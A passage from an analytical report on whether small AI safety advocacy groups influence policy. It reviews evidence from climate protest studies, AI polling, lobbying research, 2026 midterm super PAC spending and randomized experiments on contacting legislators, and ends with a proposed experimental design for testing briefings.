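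Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast between them unusually sharp. In ordinary life, people may hear about a blockade one month and a moderate group the next, and assume that the same sort of people run both.

The main test outside the laboratory concerns Just Stop Oil, whose supporters climbed gantries over London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Social Change Lab reported the results first, and Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and reached 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, the study's moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. When people's awareness of Just Stop Oil grew by one point on the survey's scale, their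 support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.09 points on average, and their identification with it by 0.14.

Those effects are small. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so even if the whole link was causal, the protests would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The researchers also could not randomly assign who heard about the protests. COP27, the UN climate conference, took place at the same time and may have made some people more aware of both organisations. Growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies (the estimate was −0.05 and not statistically significant).

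Other studies mostly agree that protesters' tactics reduce support for the protesters themselves rather than for their wider movement. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme climate protests turned people against the activists but did not reduce support for the wider movement. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports less consistent results from invented news articles about protests. A radical flank raised support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people, but in an American one with 455 it only lowered support for the radicals. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, by Vandeweerdt, used 100 real news articles, giving widely read ones a better chance of selection. Its preliminary results from British adults were mixed but mainly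 positive for environmental attitudes. This design is closer to what the public sees, because journalists had already chosen what to report and how.

### How far the climate results apply to AI

The climate studies are evidence against the idea that a few blockades would ruin the reputation of every AI safety group, but they are weaker evidence that blockades would help. Friends of the Earth is well known in Britain, and 92 per cent of respondents in the Just Stop Oil survey said afterwards that they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Few voters could name one AI safety organisation, let alone tell PauseAI from Stop AI. Social Change Lab itself suggests that the effect may be strongest in large movements, where the public can easily distinguish moderates from radicals.

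Opponents can also deliberately blur that distinction between radicals and moderates. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House already dismiss the Future of Life Institute's work as "doomerism", a label they could equally apply to protesters outside OpenAI. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, and perhaps reverse, if opponents persuade the public that the two groups belong together. Stop AI's blockades are also much milder than the stone-throwing in the climate experiment, so the contrast with moderate groups may be weaker. All these studies measured public attitudes, whereas a small AI group often depends on a few dozen officials.

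Researchers have studied AI-risk messages more than AI protest. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three online experiments with 10,800 people, in which headlines about catastrophic risk made readers more concerned about such risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. However, a change in concern just after reading a headline may not last. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk before and after the event. People who choose to attend such a talk differ from most voters, and the study had no comparison group of people who did not attend.

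### Concern about AI and willingness to vote on it

Americans were worried about AI long before the 2025 and 2026 campaigns. In an August 2023 poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI's development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Pollsters without a stake in the outcome find similar majorities. In the October 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports.

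Advocates' own polls need more careful reading. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements, and more than eight in ten supported human oversight and rejected "fast-and-loose development". Few people would choose an option described that way. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll, was a fairer test because it gave the faster option a real advantage. Eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred moving quickly to stay ahead of countries like China. The caution seems real, but it has limits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely, which puts the public closer to PauseAI than to Stop AI.

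Far fewer people vote on the issue. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues. It mattered more to supporters of Democratic candidates (54 per cent) than to supporters of Republicans (34 per cent), so the pressure on Republican officials was weaker. The AP's survey of more than 100,000 midterm voters used a stricter measure, whether AI was a "crucial" factor in their vote. Only about a quarter said it was, though about six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026).

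Even a quarter of voters could decide a close race if they agreed on what they wanted and whom to blame, but they don't appear to agree. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue. An official who ignores AI risk therefore won't necessarily lose votes to an opponent who takes it seriously.

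Voters have a much clearer view of data centres. The Pew Research Center found that 61 per cent dislike political leaders who support building them nearby and only 8 per cent like such leaders. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, dislike was about three times as common as approval. Safety campaigners could try to use that opposition, but a politician can satisfy local opponents by moving the project to another county, where the company can train the same model.

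## The view that money, events and industry consent decide

Sceptics think that briefings, bills, victims and protests matter less than advocates suppose. In their view, most lobbying changes nothing, and companies can block the AI rules they dislike. They argue that governments usually act because an outside event forces them to, and that a small group already working on the subject then takes the credit. Research on American lobbying supports part of this case but also suggests that money has less influence than many sceptics believe.

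### How often lobbying changes policy

Studies of lobbying often examine famous fights, which makes lobbyists look more powerful than they are. To avoid this, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, picked organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a better chance. They then asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years.

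Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten of the issues after two years, or on six in ten after four. When it did change, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. Advocates of modest bills expect to make progress in small steps, and these results count against that expectation, although Congress may be a poor guide to state legislatures.

Money made little difference. The richer side won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers measured wealth. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this partly to rich and poor groups lobbying on the same side. Drug companies and AIDS activists, for example, lobbied together for funding for AIDS drugs, with each company paying $5,000 towards the costs and each activist group $500. Since allies win or lose together, an organisation's own budget is a poor predictor of its success. Wealthy groups also tend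 to provoke wealthy opponents. Only 19 of the 98 issues had one side with far more resources than the other.

A statistical model that compared each side with its opponents did find an advantage for the richer side, but other factors mattered more.

| Estimated chance of success after two years | Side defending existing policy | Side seeking change |
|---|---|---|
| Few resources compared with opponents | 76% | 17% |
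| Many resources compared with opponents | 94% | 32% |
| President's administration not on the other side | 88% | 24% |
| President's administration on the other side | 29% | 6% |

A well-funded side seeking change was less than half as likely to succeed as a poorly funded side defending existing policy. This is discouraging for AI safety groups in Washington, which usually want new laws that the Trump administration opposes. But in the 2025 fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, the groups were defending existing policy, and their side won 99 to 1.

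The study also gives small groups some reason for hope. On 16 issues, business interests alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. Business won nine and the coalitions won seven. But most of the 98 issues involved at least six years of lobbying, which is longer than many AI safety groups have existed.

These results do not show that money is unimportant. Organisations may spend most on the fights they expect to be close, which would hide some of its effect. Existing policy may also reflect what wealthy groups won in earlier years. Yackee (2010), reviewing the book, wanted to know more about what does determine policy change. According to a review from the Cato Institute, money secures a place in Washington politics even when it does not bring victory, and the concerns of the poor seldom reach Congress. AI companies also started with few laws governing their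 most capable models, so they could often get what they wanted if Congress did nothing.

### Whose preferences policy follows

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that affluent citizens and business groups seemed to have substantial influence over US policy, while average citizens and mass-membership groups had little or none. They examined 1,779 proposed policies that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government adopted each one within four years, and compared the results with the views of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and 43 prominent interest groups. If they are right, officials can ignore the public even after movement-builders have won it over.

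The main criticism is that the data cannot separate the groups of citizens well enough. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, points out that the views of affluent and middle-income Americans correlate at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gilens and Page's result also changes with the assumptions used to correct for errors in the polls. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, had already argued that their model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens.

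Enns reanalysed the same policies with the public as a single group. The odds that the government would adopt a policy rose about 22-fold from the lowest level of public support in the data to the highest. The equivalent increases were about 11-fold for business groups and threefold for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business was not statistically significant, and Enns accepts that nobody can know whether this is the true model. The results still suggest that ordinary people's views matter, and that membership groups matter somewhat too.

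In an earlier exchange with Enns, Gilens argued in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that it is not enough for citizens to get policies they like. If they get them only because richer people want the same things, they have no influence of their own. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to business groups that happen to agree with the public. Neither side can use these data to measure the power of AI billionaires, because the "affluent" citizens in the study are at the 90th percentile of income. In 2022 that meant a family income of just over $155,000, roughly what two schoolteachers earn in Bakersfield, California.

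### Who meets ministers

Companies have far more access to senior officials than AI safety groups do. In their assessment of ControlAI, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, ministers met industry representatives almost nine times as often as anyone else. Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry organisations combined had 28.

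The count of 530 meetings is probably too low, since British disclosure rules leave out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers. But the comparison with ControlAI exaggerates the gap. More than 50 organisations shared those meetings, averaging about ten each at most, and ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers. Ministers also meet technology companies to discuss investment and public services, not only regulation. The ratio at the technology department is more informative than the total, although both figures come from writers with ties to ControlAI.

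A meeting is evidence of access, which need not lead to influence. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues looked at how companies might turn access into influence. They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials take up and how they understand them. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research (for example, through funding), and nine mentioned companies' control of information that regulators need.

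If the experts are right, a company can influence a law before anyone drafts it. Officials who rely on developers to explain what their models can do may never consider a rule that developers think is impractical. Small groups could counter this by offering independent expertise, as both the briefers and the drafters try to do. But Wei and colleagues collected experts' opinions about how capture works and did not measure how often companies succeed at it.

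### Whether a bill needs a company's consent

Some sceptics go further and claim that AI safety bills become law only when a leading AI company accepts them. The state frontier-model bills mostly fit this claim. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. He later signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. In New York, large AI companies opposed the RAISE Act, and Governor Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law.

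One company's acceptance is not enough, however. In August 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

It is harder to tell whether a company's acceptance is necessary. The bills that companies accepted were also milder than the ones they fought, and a cautious governor might prefer a mild bill whatever the companies think. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a mild bill that every leading company opposed, or a strict one that some of them welcomed. The condition has also become too easy to meet, because Anthropic openly favours some regulation and almost any moderate bill can now get a leading company's support.

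Legislators in both California and New York passed the stricter bills despite the industry's opposition. If companies had a veto, they exercised it through two governors, each of whom could have national ambitions or worry about losing investment. Companies have less power over measures that go directly to voters. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. These votes concerned construction rather than the safety of models, but they show that the industry can lose when voters decide directly.

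Advocates reply that a company's consent may itself result from pressure. OpenAI, for example, supported SB 1119 after Common Sense Media threatened to take similar rules to the ballot. A sceptic who saw only the final vote would conclude that the law passed because OpenAI accepted it, and would miss why the company did so.

The reply is less convincing for the frontier-model laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported outside audits in Illinois less than a year after California had removed them from SB 53, but no comparable threat explains their position. The companies may have wanted the states to follow a common standard, or expected Congress to eventually require audits anyway. To show that pressure produced consent, advocates need evidence of a company's position before and after a particular threat, which they seldom have.

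### What money achieved in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 congressional elections offered a more direct test of money's influence. Two networks of super PACs spent heavily to shape AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules and gets much of its funding from Anthropic and people tied to the company.

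*AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic barred it from spending the company's own gifts on elections. That condition has limited effect, because funding a group's other work lets the group spend more of its remaining money on campaigns. The election was therefore partly a contest between backers of rival AI companies, in which small non-profits had little to spend.

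NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own figures, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. A tracker cited by Stan counts only $79 million in spending by AI super PACs, across 68 seats. By either count, AI safety's supporters were not short of money overall, though most safety groups are small.

The most expensive fight was the June primary in which Alex Bores, who co-authored the RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan congressional seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept a well-known opponent out of Congress without gaining an ally there.

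Sceptics can answer that the attack was meant to frighten other politicians. It may have worked for a while, since Democratic advisers were telling candidates in September to avoid AI regulation. But the attack also hurt Leading the Future. After the primary, Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, also distanced himself from it.

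Both networks were cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future thought its money was more useful in primaries, where candidates are less well known and still forming their views on AI. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

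Leading the Future's allies made one large exception in South Carolina, where they spent $4.8 million supporting Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. This was a serious defeat for the network, but *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes a strong national swing to the Democrats, and several other Republican senators also lost.

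Public First also had successes in Colorado and California. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, unseated the Republican congressman Gabe Evans. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the network spent $600,000 against Evans, and that another super PAC spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in the primary. The national swing that hurt Graham also helped Rutinel, so he might have won without the spending from either group. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also won a seat, and Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him. But Wiener had been a state senator in San Francisco for almost ten years and didn't need a super PAC to become known there.

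### Why the networks' win rates are misleading

When NDTV Profit published the count, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had won, or 85 per cent, and two of its races were undecided. Public First had 10 winners among its 17 candidates, or 59 per cent. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its higher win rate does not show that it was more powerful.

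An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose one network backs 36 candidates who are certain to win and 12 who have an even chance. It can expect 42 winners out of 48 even if its money has no effect. Another network backs 17 candidates, all with even chances, and can expect eight or nine winners. If ten win, the second network has done slightly better than expected, although its success rate is far lower than the first's. To measure what the real networks achieved, researchers would need to estimate each candidate's chances before the money arrived.

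White describes backing likely winners as a deliberate strategy that crypto companies had used in 2024. It improves a super PAC's record and may also buy goodwill from people who will soon hold power. But by White's own count, the side that crypto and AI super PACs supported lost nine of the 12 competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the election. This count doesn't isolate the effect of AI money either, because it combines the two industries. Crypto groups alone spent more than $64 million on one losing campaign in Ohio.

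Even a winning candidate may not vote as donors hope. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the network planned to talk about jobs and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. Such advertisements may have made these positions more likely, because the candidates did not have to win an argument for light regulation.

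The election results are therefore poor evidence that money decides AI policy. The rules of Congress give sceptics a better argument. A bill needs both chambers and the president's signature, and usually 60 votes in the Senate, so Leading the Future can stop one without a majority if it has enough allies to delay or weaken it. But Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective said, in a syndicated story that NDTV Profit carried, that members of Congress would now be much more frightened of angry voters than of the industry's spending. The next Congress will test his claim when it votes on federal AI rules.

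### Events that open a policy window

Events are the last part of the sceptics' explanation. In the best-known theory, set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when three separate streams come together. In the problem stream, a crisis or a new statistic convinces officials that something needs fixing. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone wants them. In the politics stream, an election or a change in public mood makes officials willing to act. Kingdon called the moment when all three come together a "policy window".

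Windows usually close quickly. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, public attention may move on, or nobody may have a workable proposal. Some windows are predictable, such as when a law expires and Congress has to renew it. But Baumgartner and colleagues found that these renewals were only a small part of what lobbyists worked on, so most groups cannot simply wait for one.

The British events of 2026 fit Kingdon's theory quite well. Sobel's shutdown amendment was ready in March, but few officials saw an urgent problem until July, when the attack on Hugging Face became news. Ministers tabled their own clause on AI-related cyber incidents in October, by which time circumstances had changed much more than ControlAI's arguments.

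In the United States, the same incident and other AI-enabled hacks made the problem seem urgent. By election day, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, yet Congress had not passed a frontier-model law. In Kingdon's theory, the obstacle would be the politics stream, because the president still opposed robust regulation. In Baumgartner and colleagues' study, the administration actively defended existing policy on 18 issues, and only one of them saw significant change within two years.

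Advocates accept that they cannot arrange such events, but argue that a group with a text ready gains most from them. California offers some support for this, since Wiener and his sponsors were able to amend SB 53 within weeks of the report by Newsom's experts. No disaster had occurred, so a governor's request for advice can also create an opportunity. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law before the hacks of summer 2026, which counts against the idea that governments act only after a frightening incident.

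Officials may not use the text a safety group has prepared. British ministers wrote a clause about inspection and testing instead of adopting the shutdown powers that ControlAI had helped draft. Companies prepare texts too. OpenAI had a ballot measure ready within weeks of Common Sense Media's, and industry groups can offer Congress a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones. A crisis may persuade legislators to pass a law, but not necessarily the safety groups' version. Small groups probably have more influence over what a law contains than over when a government decides it needs one.

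## Does contact from advocates change what officials do?

To test whether contact from advocates changes what legislators do, researchers have randomly chosen which members of American legislatures get an email, a call or a briefing. Messages from constituents changed votes, and briefings from a legislature's own staff won support for bills, but lobbyists mostly had no measurable effect. None of the experiments concerned AI, and most took place in state legislatures on issues that attracted little public attention.

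### Emails and calls from constituents

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University published an early experiment on this question in 2009. Volunteers emailed a random selection of New Hampshire state legislators before a vote, asking them to support a bill. Each got only about three emails, yet their support for the bill was 20 percentage points higher than that of legislators who got none, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an online review of research on contacting legislators. Three emails may be noticeable in New Hampshire, where each legislator represents only about 3,000 people. In his conclusion, reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan suggested that phone calls might work even better.

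*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) tested whether phone calls from constituents changed how Michigan legislators voted on a 2011 bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm rang constituents of randomly chosen legislators, told them about Matt Epling, a pupil who took his own life after older students assaulted him, and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each legislator over two weeks, and none to a comparison group. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

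Legislators who got 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those who got 22. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators seldom hear from constituents about minor bills, so even a few calls stand out. He expects calls to have less effect on prominent issues that divide the parties.

Constituents' messages have also become easier to send, which makes them easier to ignore. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* points out that sending 10,000 emails now costs a group about as much as sending 100. Its survey of state legislators found that the number of messages had no effect on their responsiveness when an issue was prominent and a negative effect when it was obscure. In New Hampshire, people registered their views online more than 170,000 times for House hearings in 2025, an average of 179 per bill, according to Citizens Count's *Want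 to influence votes in the NH House?*. Legislators have told Citizens Count staff that their colleagues disregard these submissions.

Members of Congress were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that it would take 2.2 million messages to change the outcome of one vote in Congress, compared with 17,000 in Michigan's legislature. These figures are rough guesses that assume every extra message adds to the effect, but in Michigan the extra calls seemed to add nothing.

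In the experiments, legislators were also asked to vote on a named bill, whereas ControlAI's template email to American legislators expresses general concern about extinction, which gives them less to do in response. Polling may not make up for the lack of a specific request. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found in a field experiment that most state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought.

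### Briefings by staff and by lobbyists

The closest parallel to ControlAI's meetings is an experiment in an unnamed Southern state, reported in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018). A staffer for the legislature's Veterans Caucus briefed 76 members of the lower house one to one. For each member, Zelizer randomly chose four of 16 bills about veterans for the staffer to discuss. Members cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they had discussed and 8.1 per cent of the others.

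The gain came mostly from members who already tended to support the bill's sponsor. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*, measures this by how often a member had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Among members who had done so at an average rate, briefings raised cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent. They made little difference among members who rarely backed the sponsor. This fits the theory that lobbyists gain most by helping their allies, although Zelizer warns that members' prior support for the sponsor was not randomly assigned.

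Briefings could also reduce support. One bill had a serious drafting error, and members who had heard about the error were 17 points less likely to vote for the bill. Zelizer singled this bill out afterwards, so it is weak evidence, but information may be more useful to a group trying to stop a bad clause than to one trying to pass a new law.

The effect also spread between colleagues. Across two years of experiments, briefings raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points among the members who received them and by 3.5 points among officemates who had not. That supports García Martínez's account of signatories bringing in people who trust them. But the spread appeared only for bills that reached the floor, when members had to decide, whereas nobody has to decide whether to sign a statement about superintelligence.

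*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether outsiders could get similar results. In the same Southern legislature, a disabled veteran who had once worked there as an intern briefed members on veterans' bills. He was well connected and met 22 of the 24 members on his list, but his briefings had no detectable effect on cosponsorship. Members cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills he discussed, compared with 16.3 per cent in the comparison group.

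When the caucus staffer gave other members the same information, they cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills discussed. Camp and colleagues infer that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than advocates. But by chance, the staffer had been assigned a disproportionate share of the discussions of two popular bills. Adjusting for this reduces the staffer's effect to 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so this experiment alone does not show that the staffer did any better than the advocate. Zelizer's earlier experiment with the same staffer is stronger evidence.

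Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a Northeastern state, each with about 200 legislators. A private college's lobbyist, and later the president of a colleges' association, emailed them about education funding and asked for supportive tweets. In the first two experiments, legislators who also got a page of research tweeted slightly less often than those who got only the request. Both groups had heard from the lobbyist, so these results measure only the effect of adding the research page. In the last experiment, the comparison group got no email, but nobody in either group tweeted.

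Without a comparison group, the lobbyist could easily have counted some of the replies as successes. One legislator, for example, wrote, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair."

Camp and colleagues also summarise two experiments by other researchers. Yan (2020) found that a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that constituents' calls did. In *Social Lobbying*, Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying legislators' staff about an education budget item raised the legislators' public support for it by 12 points. This worked only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, not when they met in the capitol. A dinner gives the lobbyist more of the staffer's time and attention, but it may also make the staffer feel obliged to help.

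### Donors and access

Money can affect who gets a meeting even if it does not decide the policy. Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO, a liberal advocacy group, which asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to political campaigns. CREDO randomly varied whether it told an office that these members were donors. When it described them only as constituents, 2.4 per cent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5 per cent when it said they were donors, according to a news story quoted by Election Law Blog.

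Offices may have wanted future donations, or they may have assumed that donors were better informed and more likely to vote. In an interview that ThinkProgress quotes, Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between these motives. The experiment also measured only access, but a group whose supporters give to campaigns may still have an advantage that does not appear in its own budget.

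| Experiment | Contact | Outcome | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergan, New Hampshire | About three emails from volunteers | Vote | +20 |
| Bergan and Cole | 22 to 65 calls from constituents | Vote | +12 |
| Zelizer | Briefing by caucus staffer | Cosponsorship | +5 |
| Camp and colleagues, Southern state | Briefing by outside advocate | Cosponsorship | −1, not significant |
| Camp and colleagues, Northeastern state | Emails from professional lobbyists | Supportive tweet | −1, −1 and 0, none significant |
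| Grose and colleagues | Lobbying staff over dinner | Public support | +12 |
| Kalla and Broockman | Telling offices that visitors are donors | Meeting with member or chief of staff | +10 |

### Why the results differ

Who delivers the message probably explains part of the difference. A constituent can vote against a legislator, and a caucus staffer has no obvious stake in a particular bill. A lobbyist has a stake but usually no vote in the district. Advocates therefore have to give legislators some other reason to trust them.

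The issues also made persuasion easier. Few legislators want to be seen opposing veterans or defending bullies, although some Michigan Republicans objected to the anti-bullying bill. Only one of the 16 bills in Zelizer's experiment drew any votes against it. Persuading legislators to support a frontier-model bill that the White House and several large companies oppose is much harder. Members of Congress also have more staff, more lobbyists and stronger party leaders competing for their attention than most state legislators do.

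The outcomes also differ in how much commitment they require from legislators. Legislators can post a tweet or cosponsor a bill that has no chance of passing, while a vote may lose them the support of party leaders or donors. But cosponsorship still takes some commitment, because members cosponsor far fewer bills than they vote for. The Michigan and New Hampshire experiments are the most encouraging for campaigners because they measured votes.

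The null results do not cover everything lobbyists do. Camp and colleagues studied bills whose text was largely settled, so they could not test whether a group can influence the drafting. Their Northeastern experiments also left out party leaders, who may matter more than the other 200 legislators, because the college's lobbyist needed to contact those leaders regardless of the lottery.

### How large an experiment has to be

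A null result may also mean the experiment was too small. Suppose an advocacy group offers briefings to 100 randomly chosen offices and leaves another 100 alone, and 10 per cent of those left alone sign its statement anyway. The two signing rates will differ somewhat by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of such differences. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

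An effect of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time, because chance can push the estimate down as well as up. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, making 2.8 in all. If briefings raise the signing rate from 10 to 25 per cent, the calculation is:

standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.053

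smallest effect found reliably = 2.8 × 0.053 ≈ 0.15

An experiment of this size can therefore reliably detect only effects of about 15 percentage points or more. It would miss a real effect of 5 points, roughly what Zelizer found, about four times out of five. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 680 offices in each group, but Congress has only 535 voting members.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. In this example, an estimate must exceed 9 points to be significant, so if the true effect is 5 points, every significant positive estimate will be more than 1.8 times the true effect. This may partly explain why three emails seemed to have such a large effect in New Hampshire.

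Zelizer got round the problem by studying 76 legislators across 16 bills, which gave 1,216 combinations of legislator and bill, enough to detect an effect of about 5 points. The method assumes that a briefing on one bill does not change a legislator's view of another bill. Camp and colleagues used the same method, and their first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 4 to 6 points. Those experiments would probably have detected an effect close to the 12-point effect of a dinner, but they could have missed a rise in supportive tweets from 3 to 5 per cent.

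### Evidence sent to regulators

American law generally requires federal agencies, unlike legislators, to consider public comments before issuing a final rule, so a small group can submit evidence without getting a meeting. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined who submits evidence on AI. They collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, and had 2,664 left after removing short comments, copies from mass campaigns and files they could not process. They used a language model to extract the citations, checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand, and compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

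| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil-society groups | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate, and civil-society groups did so at more than three times the rate. About 42 per cent of all citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses do not use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. But a company may know things about its own models that it cannot cite or does not want to publish, so counting citations could understate its advantage.

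They also call civil-society groups "honest brokers" that widen regulators' choices, because these groups cite many kinds of source. That label is too generous, because a group can cite court cases, government reports and research papers that all support the same conclusion. Many organisations also cite themselves. In total, 38 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of the citations to an organisation's own work, and 13 of them were civil-society groups.

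Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any of this evidence changed a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they referred to comments. Agencies often mention comments they reject, which helps them defend the rule in court. A mention in a final rule is therefore evidence that the agency takes the group seriously, but not necessarily that the group's comment changed the rule.

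A ten-person group's time is probably better spent on one well-supported comment than on a thousand copies of a letter. Tran and colleagues cite research in which mass comment campaigns had little measurable influence, and a survey in which former environmental regulators said they valued data and technical recommendations.

### Testing whether briefings produce signatures

These results make it hard to interpret a statement that a legislator signs after a briefing. ControlAI's conversion rate of almost one in two has no comparison group, so it cannot measure the effect of the meetings. The experiments suggest that briefings can lead sympathetic legislators to declare support, particularly if they trust the messenger, but give little reason to expect an outside group to convert opponents. A signature is also easier to give than a vote, and Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect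 Bill Advancement?*, note that few studies connect lobbying with the final outcomes of bills.

An advocacy group could find out more without giving up any briefings. It cannot meet everyone at once, so it could randomize the order. For example, it could list 600 legislators in several American states, leaving out the leaders and committee chairs it must meet immediately. It would pair similar legislators by state, party and past votes, then randomly choose one from each pair to brief early. Legislators who share an office should all be briefed early or all be briefed later, since Zelizer found that the effect of briefings spreads between officemates.

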